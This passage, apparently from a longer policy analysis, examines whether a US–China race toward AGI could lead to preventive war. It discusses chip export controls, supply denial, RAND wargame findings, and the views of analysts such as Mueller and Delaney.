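In this model, no shift in power justifies a war with losses of 9 or more out of 10. A nuclear war between great powers would almost certainly cause losses that large, so war would make sense to leaders only if they thought they could escape retaliation or keep the fighting small. The monopolist is more likely to believe this, since it alone might have AI that could weaken the other side's response. So although the displaced country would have more to fear, the monopolist might be more willing to use force.

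Rendall and colleagues note that policymakers have never dealt with superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that a government might do so again if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves in a rapid cycle. Unlike the Soviet missiles in Cuba, which were plainly a military threat, rapid growth would look like commerce for a good while.

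### What leaders seem to believe

Official documents in both China and the United States already tie the economy to national security. The Chinese government's 2011 white paper on peaceful development counts the basic safeguards for sustainable economic and social development among the country's core interests. The American *National Security Strategy* of 2017 quotes President Trump's statement that economic security is national security. Hendrycks and colleagues repeat the idea to argue for making chips at home.

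Such phrases are weak evidence about war. William Simon used similar words in 1975 to justify a fee on imported oil, and American governments have since used them mainly to defend tariffs and limits on foreign investment. The Chinese wording covers the conditions that development depends on. A blockade would remove those conditions, and Chinese officials could argue that a technology embargo would too, but a rival growing richer would not. On a plain reading, the Chinese wording fits strangulation much better than displacement.

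American politicians talk more openly about a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme to build AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project. Mitre, a RAND researcher, told a Senate committee that AGI might bring a decisive "wonder weapon" or shift the instruments of national power. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If he means this literally, he thinks the loser loses everything, but it is also a slogan for loosening regulation and may mean no more than that.

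There is less sign of alarm in China. CNAS considered four interpretations of Beijing's policy and concluded that it is a messy mixture of all of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government, but it is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. Mazarr, summarizing the reporting, writes that Chinese experts do not see a moment of strategic defeat approaching and consider wide use of AI as important as having the best model. According to Delaney, a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence.

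This scepticism lowers the risk of a preventive attack for now, because leaders will not fight to stop something they do not expect. If they turned out to be wrong, however, they would have to revise their views quickly, after the United States had already pulled ahead. They would have had less time to adapt their industry and strengthen their nuclear forces than a government that had watched the gap widen for ten years.

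RAND exercises show how beliefs about AGI can affect the advice a president receives. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants played senior American officials advising the president. They received intelligence reports that China's leaders had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second round, a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI and asked the government for support.

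Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough to bypass the government's usual procedures. Their view of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about falling behind than about AI safety wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's, while those who put safety first would have given up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

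The exercise fits Mueller's view that beliefs about AGI matter more than what it can do. But the causation may partly run the other way, since people who already distrust China may be quicker to believe that it would gain a decisive advantage. The aggressive responses also ranged widely, and participants often proposed investment, looser energy rules and giving AI companies access to classified data, none of which is an act of war. Because the exercise tested how Americans might advise an American president, it is much less informative about Chinese leaders, whose discussions outsiders rarely see.

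If beliefs matter this much, talking up AGI is itself risky. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do in war or coercion, but concedes that AI companies, which talk it up to attract investment, have a louder voice than the government. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise warn that expecting an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage encourages an all-out race. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks and to prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which shares two writers with *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argues that believing AGI will bring a decisive advantage gives nations a reason to go to war to stop their adversaries from getting it.

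### When displacement is joined to denial

Leaders of a country that was falling behind would have much more reason for alarm if its rival also withheld chips, AI services or markets than if the country could still buy what it needed. Japan faced such a rival in 1941, when the United States was building warships faster than Japan could and had cut off its oil. Britain in 1900 was losing ground to the United States but could still buy American grain and cotton.

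American controls on chip exports to China act slowly because the chips China already has keep working. A country could lose AI services much faster. Japan had stockpiled up to two years' worth of oil, but no country can stockpile the work of a system that runs in someone else's data centres. A country that produced 100 before AI might produce 150 by renting foreign AI workers. If it lost them, it would produce only 90, because the people who used to do the work would have moved on. Its dependence, in Copeland's sense, would be 60. Downloadable models give some protection, because a foreign government cannot recall them, but only to a country with enough chips to run them.

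China has strong models of its own, so it has little to fear from losing American AI services. Countries that rent most of their AI are more exposed, but many are American allies that are very unlikely to fight the United States. Losing export markets would hurt China more than losing those services. If American firms used AI to undercut Chinese exports while tariffs kept Chinese goods out, China would have less export income to buy foreign equipment and build its own chip industry.

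The theory that cut-offs cause war implies that displacement would raise the risk of war, because a country that falls behind is less able to resist a cut-off. In the hold-up model, if displacement cut a challenger's chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.3, the highest cost of war at which fighting is worthwhile would roughly double, from about 0.12 to about 0.23. The dominant country's promises not to cut off supplies would also become less believable. China can now answer chip controls by withholding rare earths, but a rival growing at 30% a year could open its own mines and refineries, or find substitutes, and would have less to lose from imposing a complete ban.

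The theory that being overtaken causes war gives a different reason for concern, because in that theory peace depends on early concessions from the rising state. In the earlier example, the declining state's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.70 to 0.66. Even if the rising state gives up its whole share for one period, peace is worth only 6.04 to the declining state, against 6 for war. If the rising state gives up only half of the stake, peace is worth about 5.5, and the declining state does better by fighting. A rising power that restricts supplies is withdrawing benefits when it most needs to offer them.

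Denial also prolongs a lead. If chip controls delayed the slower country's jump to 30% growth by three years, that country would end up half its rival's size. Burdette and Demelash count an expectation of lasting advantage among the beliefs that make an attack more likely, and controls meant to preserve a lead encourage that expectation. The controls also weaken the most attractive peaceful alternative, which is catching up. Delaney thinks catching up could remove China's reason to attack, but adds that a shortage of computing power might leave China uncompetitive even if it had the same models as the United States.

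Mueller directly compares this with 1941 and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI might feel as desperate as Japan's did. Japan could try to seize the oil it needed, but seizing Taiwan would probably stop the island's chip factories, and bombing American data centres would not bring China any chips. An attack could, however, slow the United States. Mueller and two RAND colleagues point out that a state losing the race might accept heavy damage to its own AI industry to do greater damage to the leader's. If each side destroyed the other's largest data centres, the one with more of them would lose more.

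An attack out of the blue is still unlikely, because it would risk nuclear war over a loss that takes years to develop. War could more plausibly grow out of a crisis over Taiwan that began for other reasons. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make such a crisis more likely to lead to fighting. Chinese leaders who expected to be much weaker in five years would have less reason to let the crisis end peacefully. Delaney notes that once a war had begun, attacks on American AI sites would seem less outlandish. Cyberattacks and sabotage could come earlier, since a government may think it can hide them. Mueller expects major wars to remain the easiest to deter, and worries more about small attacks that escalate.

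The leading country might also turn to force if denial failed. If China made or smuggled enough good chips to come close to AGI despite the controls, a president who had called AGI a matter of survival would have to accept the loss of the American lead or do something harsher. England similarly moved from trade laws to seizing Dutch ships, and Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies points to the same danger. CNAS wants American officials to rehearse when and how they might act to keep China from building AGI. Such an exercise might show that there are few good options, but the recommendation assumes that an American government may one day want to use them.

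Some chip controls leave a rival the means to grow. Hendrycks and colleagues concentrate on keeping chips away from terrorists and small pariah states, mostly by licensing sales and tracking where each chip goes. A government could do that and still sell chips to a rival for commercial use. Mueller finds that positive incentives tend to work best when the benefits continue for as long as the other side behaves well, and when neither side gains much by breaking the agreement. Regular chip sales under inspection would meet the first condition, but they would meet the second only while the United States still needed something from China in return.
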